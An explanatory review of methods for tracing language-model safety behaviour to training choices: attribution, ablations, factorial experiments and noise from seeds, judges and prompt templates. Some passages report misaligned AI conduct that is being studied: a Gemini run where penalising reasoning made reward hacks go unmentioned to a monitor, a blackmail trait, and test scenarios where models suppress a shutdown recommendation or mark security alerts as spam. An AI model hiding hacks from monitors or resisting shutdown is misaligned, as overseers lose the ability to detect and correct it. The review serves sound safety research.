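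Removing data seems more dependable when the target is knowledge, because specific facts have to appear somewhere in the training data, whereas a model can learn flattery from almost any friendly conversation. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text about biological weapons risks out of the pretraining data. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of research papers on the subject, models trained on the filtered data did noticeably worse on an exam about it than models trained on unfiltered data.

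Anyone who uses attribution to explain a safety failure should retrain the model twice, once without the flagged examples and once without a random set of the same size. If the two retrained models behave alike, the attribution ranking hasn't explained the failure, however plausible the flagged examples look.

### Learning rates, optimisers and training stages

All these methods attribute behaviour to training examples while holding the rest of the training recipe fixed. An influence function describes one set of trained weights, and a datamodel is defined for one learning algorithm. The trajectory formula includes the learning rate, but only as a known constant. A developer can't use any of these methods to find out what a lower learning rate would have done.

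This can make the data look more responsible than it is. In the earlier invented example, one model was trained on bad data at the high learning rate. Perfect attribution scores for that model would correctly assign 24 percentage points of misaligned answers to the bad examples. But lowering the learning rate would remove 12 of those points without deleting any examples, and we couldn't learn that from scores for individual examples.

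Training stages pose a similar problem. Murray and colleagues studied the finished Tülu 3 but searched only its supervised fine-tuning data, and their retraining did not include full reinforcement learning. They found early evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what the model learned before. Multi-stage influence functions can trace an output back to pretraining examples, but they still attribute it to examples rather than to decisions such as adding a stage. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so much of what it learns from isn't in any dataset that the developer chose.

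Datamodels could get around this limit, because their regression accepts any variable that differs between runs. A researcher could add columns for the learning rate and the optimiser, and vary both along with the data. That would be a factorial experiment with groups of data among its factors, and it would need the repeated training that attribution was meant to avoid.

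## The case for ablations and factorial experiments

A developer who has to retrain a model anyway to check an attribution may prefer to start with an ablation, which doesn't require approximating a Hessian or fitting an emulator. The comparison is also causal, because the developer changes one training choice and keeps the rest the same, so only that change or chance can explain a difference between the two models. This avoids the problem of correlated choices, which confound analyses of models that other people have trained.

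Ablations also need few training runs. If the model already exists, each suspected ingredient takes one more run, so testing ten ingredients takes ten runs, compared with 110 for a Morris screening and 1,024 for a complete grid. The result gives the direction of the ingredient's effect and its size in the units of the behaviour measure. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have used one such run to find out how the model would behave without the thumbs-up signal.

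### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes write that they are about to take a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Researchers call such shortcuts *reward hacking*, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the ones the model mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning itself. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

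The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, and compared its start with its end:

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
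| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, not how many hacks the model mentioned. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, about 10%. So the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, but apparently in fewer or different words. The fourfold increase in silent hacks is the more worrying number for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

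An ablation needs a second run, because a model changes in many ways during training and comparing the start and end of one run doesn't isolate the cause. The model might have stopped discussing its hacks without any penalty, for instance because its reasoning became shorter. In a second, comparable run, the part of training that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google concludes that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in the first run. This is reasonable, because mentions fell by about 61% with the penalty on the reasoning and barely changed without it.

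The second run is less help in explaining the 26% increase in hacking. Models often learn to exploit a flawed reward as training goes on, so the increase might have happened without the penalty too. "Comparable" is also weaker than "identical", and with one run of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance. Even so, two small runs were enough to answer a practical question about what information the reward should be based on. An influence function could not have answered it, because the cause was not a training example.

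### Removing a whole stage

Developers can remove an entire stage of training as well as a single setting. Later stages take less compute to remove, because developers usually save intermediate versions of a model. They can skip the last stage without training anything new, but if they skip an early one, they have to repeat everything after it.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes an ablation of this kind on large commercial models. The researchers applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They left out the later stages, including reinforcement learning, and compared the results with the production models. The tests covered needless refusals, unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and moral dilemmas. In another test, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat on the timing.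 The researchers also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The shortened and full versions behaved very similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and it limits this claim to Gemini. The team can use this finding to decide where to intervene.

The experiment can't show how much pretraining and supervised fine-tuning each contributed, since every model in it had both. It also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning made so little difference. Google's reinforcement learning may do little for safety, as a reader of the post proposed, or it may produce much the same caution as the supervised fine-tuning. If either stage is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, removing only one changes nothing, and a developer who tests each stage by removal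 would conclude that neither matters. OpenAI suspected the opposite pattern in its GPT-4o update, where removing either change would have made that change look fully responsible. A third version of the model, with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning, would distinguish the two explanations.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing ingredient. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and that other models lack, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. These two traits came largely from the *teacher*, an existing model used to write the answers in the fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts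 did not.

Both experiments remove the original answers from the training data, but only one changes the behaviour. One possible reason is that when the prompts are dropped, the other answers from the same teacher still carry the trait, whereas answers from a new teacher train the model to do something else. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast between deleting examples and rewriting them. An ablation report should therefore say what, if anything, replaced the removed data, because "we removed the teacher's answers" could describe either experiment.

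### Estimating the effect of a stage without retraining

For early stages, where an ablation costs the most, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose estimating the result instead. They treat a stage S as a set of training updates and define its effect as

effect of S = γ(θ with S) − γ(θ without S)

Here γ is the behaviour measure and θ the final weights. The second term refers to a hypothetical model whose training skipped every update in S and was otherwise the same.

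The estimate starts with a single update. Suppose that update t moved the weights by Δₜ. Without it, the weights would have been different by that amount, and each later update would have enlarged or reduced the difference. In the simplest case, with no momentum or weight decay, the estimated effect of update t on behaviour is

∇γᵀ × [product over later updates k of (I − ηₖHₖ)] × Δₜ

where η is the learning rate and H the Hessian of the loss. This is the same chain that trajectory-based attribution uses for single training examples, but here it carries forward a whole update. The full version also keeps track of momentum and weight decay. To estimate the effect of a stage, Zhang and colleagues add up the effects of its updates. The expensive part doesn't depend on γ, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it for any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights.

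A model with one weight shows why adding up the effects of small ablations can give the wrong total. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, so that each update moves the weight a tenth of the way towards its target. The first stage makes ten updates towards 10, which bring the weight to 6.51. The second stage makes ten updates back towards 0, which leave it at 2.27. Without the first stage the weight would have stayed at 0, so the true effect of that stage is 2.27. But skipping only one of its ten updates lowers the final weight by 0.135, and ten times that is 1.35. The sum is too small because the other updates partly make up for the missing one. For the same reason, removing one of two redundant stages can show no effect.

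Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ C D² e^(2ηΛ(K − s))

D is the total size of the stage's updates, and K − s is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. Λ measures how quickly two slightly different training runs drift apart, and C depends on how sharply the loss and the behaviour measure curve. Because of the exponential, the guarantee is weakest for early stages of long runs, the stages a developer would most like to avoid repeating.

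They also retrained models with stages skipped and compared the real effects with the estimates. The table shows correlations across test examples.

| Task and model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs (ResNet) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (Gemma 3) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (DenseNet) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The first two rows roughly fit the theory, since the earliest stage has the lowest correlation, but on the X-rays the last stage has the lowest. A high correlation means that the method can identify which test examples a stage affected most, but not that its estimates are the right size. If every estimate for one stage were 40% too small, as in the one-weight model, the correlation would still be perfect, but someone comparing that stage with another could blame the wrong one.

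Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test on the toxic-comments task, where models tend to associate words for race, gender or religion with toxicity. They divided the training into ten stages and estimated how much each strengthened the model's ability to predict whether a comment contained such words. The model relied less on the words when they retrained it without the three highest-scoring stages, and more when they retrained it without the two stages with negative scores. This suggests that a developer with limited money could sensibly use the estimate to select stages, then run real ablations to check their effects.

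The method is not yet ready for use on large assistants. It assumes an SGD-based optimiser, and Deng and colleagues found that trajectory scores are much worse when the model was trained with AdamW. It also needs a record of the gradients and optimiser states from training. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on large models as an open question.

### Different starting recipes give different answers

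The result of even a perfect ablation holds only for the recipe it starts from. In the invented example with two kinds of fine-tuning data and two learning rates, the misaligned-answer rate on harmless data was 14% at the low learning rate and 10% at the high one. On bad data, it was 22% at the low rate and 34% at the high one. If four teams each started from a different one of these recipes and changed one thing, they would report the following effects.

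| Starting recipe | Effect of a high rather than a low learning rate | Effect of bad rather than harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, low learning rate | −4 points | +8 points |
| Harmless data, high learning rate | −4 points | +24 points |
| Bad data, low learning rate | +12 points | +8 points |
| Bad data, high learning rate | +12 points | +24 points |

Two teams would recommend a high learning rate as a safety measure and two would warn against it. More seeds would not settle the disagreement, because none of the teams has made a mistake. The same problem arises when researchers present ablations by adding one change after another and crediting each with the improvement at its step, as they often do. They would credit the learning rate with +12 points if they changed the data first, but with −4 if they changed the learning rate first.

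Saltelli and Annoni's geometric argument, about the ball that one-at-a-time changes never leave, measures how much a set of ablations leaves unexplored. For k factors, the ball's share of the cube of settings is

π^(k/2) / (Γ(k/2 + 1) × 2^k)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For k = 10 this is π⁵/(120 × 1,024), or about 0.25%. The share falls so fast because most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, where many factors are far from their central values at once.

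Ten on/off choices give 1,024 possible recipes. A starting recipe and ten ablations cover 11 of them, about 1%, and each ablation differs from the starting recipe in only one choice. Unless the combined effect of several choices is the sum of their separate effects, this limited coverage matters to an auditor, or to a developer who tests ten improvements separately and then ships them together. It matters little to a developer who will only make small changes to one recipe.

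### Varying several choices in a planned pattern

A factorial design also tests combinations of choices, and it can need fewer runs than changing one choice at a time. Suppose a study has five on-or-off choices and trains 16 models. Each choice is on in eight models and off in the other eight, with the other choices balanced between the two groups. The estimated effect of a choice is the difference between the two groups' averages, so all 16 runs contribute to all five estimates. A researcher who changed one choice at a time would need 48 models for the same precision, because they would have to train the starting recipe and each of the five variants eight times.

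The estimates are also more general because they average over many starting recipes. In the two-factor example, the high learning rate has an average effect of (−4 + 12)/2 = +4 points. The interaction is half the difference between the two effects, (12 − (−4))/2 = 8 points, so the design also measures the disagreement between the four teams.

A complete factorial design doubles in size with each new choice. A *fractional* design runs a balanced selection of the combinations, but the savings have a price called *aliasing*. This means that some effects produce exactly the same pattern in the selected runs, so no analysis can separate them. We can see this by adding a third factor, LoRA rank, to the example. Assume that rank has no effect at all. A complete design would need eight runs, but a researcher could choose these four:

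| Data | Learning rate | LoRA rank | Misaligned-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | High | 14% |
| Harmless | High | Low | 10% |
| Bad | Low | Low | 22% |
| Bad | High | High | 34% |

The average is 24% at high rank and 16% at low rank, but this 8-point difference comes from the interaction between data and learning rate. The researcher set the rank high exactly when the data and the learning rate were both at their first setting or both at their second, so these four runs can't separate the effect of rank from that interaction. The selection still looks fair, because each pair of factors appears in all four combinations of settings. Repeating the runs with new seeds would only measure the false effect more precisely, and the researcher would have to run the four missing combinations to expose it.

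Larger fractions alias an effect only with more complicated ones. For ten on-or-off choices, a standard 128-run design separates all single effects and pairwise interactions from one another. A 32-run design still separates single effects from pairwise interactions, but it aliases some pairwise interactions with each other. Designs with 12 or 16 runs mix single effects with pairwise interactions, as in the table. The smallest designs are therefore suitable for a first screening, and only if the researcher expects interactions to be small.

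### Five changes in sixteen combinations

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied such a design to language models. Developers keep publishing improvements to the standard recipe, each usually measured against a different starting point, and Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, tested whether five of them still help when combined:

- *Experts* divide part of each layer into many small networks, of which only a few process any given token.
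- *Muon* is an optimiser that replaces AdamW for most of the weights.
- The *hybrid* replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a layer that keeps a running memory of the text.
- *Extra normalisation* rescales the numbers that pass between parts of the model at more points.
- The *attention gate* lets the model turn down the output of an attention layer.

The models had about 51.5 million active parameters (the weights used to process each token) and trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. Of the 32 possible combinations, Sengupta selected the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on: five with one change, ten with three and one with all five. Sengupta ran each combination with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. In this design, single effects and pairwise interactions can be distinguished from one another, but each single effect is aliased with (can't be distinguished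 from) the interaction of the other four changes, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three.

The outcome was the validation loss in nats, units based on natural logarithms. A decrease of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Sengupta reports the effects in the table's second column but not the variance shares, which were calculated here by squaring each published effect and dividing the result by the sum of all the squares.

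| Change | Average effect on loss | Share of variance alone | Share including pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0983 | 66.6% | 68.3% |
| Muon | −0.0506 | 17.6% | 20.2% |
| Hybrid | −0.0365 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0194 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Attention gate | +0.0018 | Less than 0.1% | 1.5% |
| All ten pairwise interactions together | | 4.0% | |

These shares are first-order and total-effect indices for a recipe space in which each change is on half the time, provided that interactions of three or more changes are negligible. A well-designed factorial experiment therefore provides a sensitivity analysis without extra runs. The effects here are mostly additive, and one ingredient dominates. Some of the improvement from experts may come from the larger total number of weights rather than from the routing. The models with experts had about 161 million weights, three times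 as many as the others, although they used only a third of them for each token.

A developer deciding whether to keep a modest improvement can't ignore the interactions, even though they account for only 4% of the variance. Variance shares are calculated from squared effects, so small effects count for less. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by only 0.038 with it. That difference of 0.024 is larger than the average effect of extra normalisation.

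The attention gate is the best argument in the study against relying on single ablations. Added alone to the plain model, it lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as extra normalisation did on average. A paper reporting only this comparison would have recommended it. Across the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the loss by an average of 0.0018, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043. (The gate adds weights, so Sengupta made other parts of the model narrower to compensate. A gate that came on top of the existing weights might do better.)

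So which of the other changes made the gate useless? The published numbers don't identify one. If only single effects and pairs mattered, the gate's effect on the plain model would be its average effect minus its four pairwise interactions:

0.0018 − (0.0116 − 0.0068 − 0.0052 + 0.0012) = +0.001

The observed effect was −0.019. The gap of 0.020 is several times the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 0.0036. The comparison with the plain model used only one seed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. More probably, some interaction of three or more changes affects the gate, and the aliasing hides it. The assumption behind the variance shares therefore seems to hold well enough for the large effects and poorly for the smallest one.

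Sengupta points out another gap. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16, but it might have done even better without the gate, and no run left out only the gate. The design has no true ablations for any of the changes, because any two of its recipes differ in at least two places. A developer who wants both kinds of answer could add the five recipes that each lack one change, which would take ten more runs with two seeds per recipe.

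Running each combination twice also had a large effect on the conclusions. With one seed, there are as many effects to estimate as runs, which leaves no data for estimating the noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their spread as noise. Because most of the effects were real, this gave a variation between runs of 0.020, nearly six times the later estimate from the repeated runs. With the workaround, only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid were distinguishable from chance. Using the estimate from the repeated runs, extra normalisation and six of the pairwise interactions were distinguishable too.

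A developer still has to turn such effects into a decision, and *FACTORS* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing so. It estimates single effects and pairwise interactions from a factorial design or existing logs, then searches for the recipe with the best predicted performance after subtracting penalties for cost and uncertainty. The uncertainty penalty would suit safety work, where a recipe that is probably fine may still be too risky. But the procedure ignores interactions among three or more factors, which can make its results misleading, as in the attention gate example.

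All these results concern loss or general performance rather than safety, but the design would transfer easily to fine-tuning. Testing sixteen combinations of five fine-tuning choices, with two seeds each, would cost about $64 if each run took one GPU-hour at $2, not counting the cost of scoring the answers. Effects on safety behaviour might not add up as neatly, partly because a misaligned-answer rate can't fall below zero. Suppose that a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time and that two changes each multiply the odds of such an answer by five. Either change alone raises the rate to 4.8%. Both together raise it to 20%, rather than the 8.6% they would give if their effects added up in percentage points. The changes don't interact on the odds scale, but their interaction in percentage points accounts for more than half of the final rate, and percentage points are what matter to the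 people who receive the answers.

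## How much of the difference between models is chance

Every method described so far involves comparing trained models, and a difference between two recipes is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same recipe usually differ. People who simulate epidemics have the same problem, because identical settings can produce a large outbreak in one run and a small one in the next. Statisticians call such programs *stochastic simulators* and have adapted Sobol' indices to them.

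### The seed as a source of variance

The simplest adaptation adds a "seed variable" to the inputs, an idea that *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) credits to Iooss and Ribatet. The outcome becomes

Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ, Z)

where Z stands for everything random in the run. Z is independent of the factors, so the variance splits as before, with an extra part for chance. The analyst estimates this part by repeating runs with the same settings.

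In the invented study of data (D) and learning rate (L), the misaligned-answer rate was Y = 20 + 8D + 2L + 4DL, with a variance of 84. Suppose seeds add random variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, which raises the variance by 4² = 16 to a total of 100. If the researchers train four models per recipe and average their scores, the variance due to chance falls to 16/4 = 4.

| Source of variance | One seed per recipe | Average of four seeds | No noise |
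|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 64.0% | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| Learning rate alone | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Interaction of the two | 16.0% | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Chance | 16.0% | 4.5% | 0% |

Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, give the general rule. With m repeats per recipe, noise multiplies each first-order index by

V / (V + σ²/m)

where V is the variance between recipes (84 here) and σ² the variance between seeds (16). The factor is 0.84 for one seed and 0.95 for four. It is the same for every training choice, so noise doesn't change their order.

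Total-effect indices, by contrast, come out too high. The standard estimate compares pairs of recipes that differ in one factor, and if the two runs also have different seeds, half their average squared difference includes the full seed variance of 16. The learning rate's total effect then comes out as (20 + 16)/100 = 0.36 instead of 0.24. A factor that does nothing gets 0.16, so the analyst would never see a total effect near zero and could not safely drop any factor.

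Using the same seed for every model would remove the effect of chance from comparisons between recipes if the seed shifted every recipe's score by the same amount, because the shift would cancel. If the shift depends on the recipe, it doesn't cancel, and researchers who use only one seed will mistake it for an effect of the training choices. The total index for noise in *Global sensitivity analysis for models described by stochastic differential equations* (2018) includes both kinds of shift.

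*Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023), a study of simulated rock fractures, argues that the seed variable is imaginary because nobody can observe or control it and the distance between two of its values has no meaning. Developers can usually set the seed of a training run, but seed 43 is still no more like seed 42 than seed 9,000 is. An emulator therefore can't learn a trend across seeds, and the analyst has to treat them as random draws. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) instead treats the indices themselves as random quantities that vary with the seed. If the index for the data stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 for every seed tried, that would be good evidence that the data matters.

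The amount of noise can also depend on the recipe. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, suggests a separate sensitivity analysis of the noise variance to find which inputs make results less predictable. A safety team would care about this because an analysis of averages would miss such differences. Suppose two recipes both average 22% misaligned answers, but the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points for the first and 6 for the second. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first recipe almost never produces a model above a 30% limit, while the second does so about 9% of the time.

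### New recipes or repeated runs

Most research groups have a fixed number of runs to spend, and each repeat costs them a new recipe. If they only want to estimate an average over recipes, repeats are a waste. With n recipes and m seeds each, the variance of the estimated average is

V/n + σ²/(nm) = (mV + σ²)/T

where T = nm is the total number of runs. This grows with m. Take a study with many possible recipes and the same variances as in the example. With 240 runs, the standard error is 0.65 points for 240 recipes run once, but 1.2 points for 60 recipes run four times.

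Repeats are useful for estimating σ². The variance between noisy scores is V + σ²/m on average, and without repeats the two terms can't be separated. If averaging is the only way to reduce the noise, the number of recipes should grow as T^(2/3) and the number of repeats as T^(1/3), where T is the total number of runs, by a classical result that Kouye and Mazo cite. For 240 runs, ignoring constants, this gives about 39 recipes with six seeds each.

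Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, work out the constants for a related scheme, in which a "repeat" holds one factor fixed and redraws everything else. The best split of the budget depends on the index being estimated. A factor with a small index needs more repeats, because the error from having too few is larger relative to its effect. They therefore use a tenth of the budget for a pilot to choose the split. They also analyse estimators that correct for the noise instead of averaging it away, some of which need only a small, fixed number of repeats. With the best of these estimators, a budget a thousand times larger cuts the mean squared error a thousandfold, compared with a hundredfold for simple averaging.

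The same idea could be applied to a study of fine-tuning with little extra compute. With 240 runs, researchers could train 200 recipes once and then train 40 of them, chosen at random, a second time. Half the average squared difference within the 40 pairs estimates σ². If the noise is similar across recipes, this estimate would typically be off by about 22%, or 3.6 if σ² is 16. That is accurate enough to subtract from the variance.

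In a study with only four recipes, any extra run has to repeat one of them with a new seed. In the example, the average effects are 16 points for the data and 4 for the learning rate, and the interaction is 8 points. With one seed per recipe, each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so the data effect is clear, the interaction is borderline and the learning rate effect can't be distinguished from chance. Four seeds per recipe halve the standard error, which makes the learning rate effect borderline.

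### How far seeds move safety scores

A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets of 14,624 questions and answers. It used five seeds for each combination and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. The score was the share of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfilled. Scores varied most for the Llama model after four passes through a dataset called Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Five draws from a normal distribution that span 9 points suggest a standard deviation of about 4. The other cases varied less, and some of the spread came from randomness in the replies rather than in training.

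In the same experiments, fine-tuning on either dataset made both open models substantially more harmful. Smaller effects, such as the Llama models' higher harmfulness at a higher sampling temperature, were less certain. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

Fine-tuning seeds leave out the randomness of pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, included both. They took base models with 1 billion weights that another group had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models, each of which answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals) 20 times.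 The variance in the average rate of non-refusal split as follows:

| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Order of the safety-training examples | 19% | 11–37% |

About half the difference between these models was due to chance, although the intervals are wide. Including a deliberately toxic dataset among the 25 would probably have raised the first figure.

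A developer who compared two of these datasets by training one model on each would often choose the wrong one. Chang and colleagues found that such comparisons reversed the order given by the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. An estimate of a dataset's average rate from a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between the datasets. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduces the error to 1.99 points. Repeating only the safety training takes less compute but reduces the error less. If the variance shares in the table apply, three repeats on one base model would reduce it to about 3 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below about 2.7.

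Other studies confirm that the size of the noise varies a lot. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18 on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared recipes for teaching a model to reason in a language with little training data, then reran a recipe with only the seed changed. The scores varied between runs about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

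Large effects are easy to distinguish from this noise. *DACE* (2026) trains a model against an automated attacker that improves along with it. With three seeds per method, its main safety advantages over a rival method were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread, but the advantages would still exceed it if the estimate were several times too low. The study treated the differences in compliance with harmless requests and in instruction following as noise.

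*No Safe Dose* (2026) gives a closer case, with image generators instead of language models. It trained five models on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none, then measured each model's output with five generation seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the average rate of unsafe output was 21.5–22.1% for the first group and 16.7–18.8% for the second. The training seed explained 6% of the variance in the first group and 55% in the second, so an estimate of noise from one group would have been badly wrong for the other. The published intervals match those calculated by treating all 25 measurements per group as independent, although they came from only five models. Allowing for this widens the second interval to roughly 15–20%, which is still below the first.

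This check requires more than one seed. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets with only one seed for each combination, and they acknowledge that their error bars leave out much of the variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs across many models, such as the increase in deception they report, but it could explain a difference between two particular models.

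### Noise in the measurement

Even one fixed model gets different scores in different tests. Suppose an evaluator puts 400 independent prompts to a model that misbehaves 20% of the time. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 points. If the standard deviation of 4 points in the example includes this error, measurement accounts for 4 of the 16 units of variance and training for the other 12. Using four times as many prompts would reduce the standard deviation only from 4 to 3.6 points, whereas training four models and testing each on 400 prompts would halve it. More prompts are cheap, but they can't remove the noise from training.

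Answers in the usual test for emergent misalignment are not fully independent, because the test takes many answers to each of eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, taking 50 answers to each question multiplies the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 compared with asking 400 separate questions, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 4.9. Comparisons between models are more precise than this if all the models answer the same eight questions, but the results may then hold only for those questions.

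Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often individual refusals change. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights, at four temperatures with five sampling seeds each. Each answer counted as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 answers. At temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token, 5–12% of verdicts still changed because of small differences in GPU arithmetic and inconsistent judging. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

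These figures are less of a problem for attribution than they seem, because the share of requests with at least one changed verdict grows with the number of answers, and individual changes largely cancel in an average over 876 requests. The changes matter much more when tracing one particular harmful reply to its training examples, since the same model might refuse on the next attempt. For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

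Judges add errors that more sampling doesn't remove. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89.1% of verdicts. In Chang and colleagues' study, the judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8%, because the judge often failed to recognise refusals. The ranking of recipes may still be correct if the judge makes the same mistakes for all of them, but if one recipe teaches a style of refusal that the judge misreads, that recipe will appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

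### Prompt templates and decoding settings

An evaluator also has to choose how to word the prompt, sample the answer and score it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied these choices for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five tests of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusal. They used four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three different numbers of worked examples and two scoring methods, which gave 612 valid combinations of model, test and settings.

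Qwen2.5-7B's score on the TruthfulQA test ranged from 0.14 to 0.69 with no change to the model. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, an evaluator could rank the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing suitable settings. Li and colleagues also split the variance for the tests where the model writes its answer freely. The last column here shows the remaining variance.

| Test | Model | Template, decoding and worked examples | Interactions between pairs | Rest |
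|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 14.9% |
| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 14.6% |

On three of the four tests, the settings mattered more than the choice of model. But the settings are not noise, since an evaluator can remove a template's own effect from the comparison, however large it is, by using the same template for every model. An interaction between model and settings can still reverse a comparison, as when a template suits one model but not another. The table's fourth column combines these interactions with those among the settings themselves, so it overstates the risk to an evaluator who keeps the settings fixed. It also gives a good reason to vary several settings at once, since single effects leave 41–54% of the variance unexplained.

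The size of these effects may not carry over to other models. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of two of the models, with 32 and 34 billion weights, in a few basic settings. On XSTest, the range of scores shrank from 35 to 7 points for one and from 14 to 2 for the other, but on TruthfulQA it grew for both. Errors can also cause some of the variation in such studies. An early version of their code cut off the end of long prompts, including the question. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, one score moved by 51 points.

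This suggests treating the template as another factor in a sensitivity analysis of training. That needs no extra training, because researchers can test each model with several templates and check whether a training choice has the same effect under all of them.

### Features of the test environment

Tests of AI agents use whole scenarios rather than lists of questions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, estimated how 12 features of such scenarios affect behaviour across 23 models. In the 11 scenarios, a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down or marking a security alert as spam.

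Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, a threat to replace it, and whether the bad action would succeed. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. The researchers set each feature randomly and independently, as in a sensitivity analysis, and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of bad behaviour. For example, doubling the odds raises a 20% rate of bad behaviour to 33%.

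To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much better the regression predicts behaviour with the strategic features alone (A), with the others alone (B) and with all 12 (C). The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

This is the Shapley value for two groups, though Järviniemi and colleagues don't call it that. The formula averages what strategic features contribute when they are added first (A) and when they are added second (C − B). Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained part, and their share was between 30% and 70% for most models.

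Giving the model a goal, introducing a goal conflict, and instructing the model to avoid misaligned actions or to act independently had the largest effects. Whether the bad action would succeed made little difference. Filler text increased bad behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, so the same change to a test could widen or close the gap between two developers' models.

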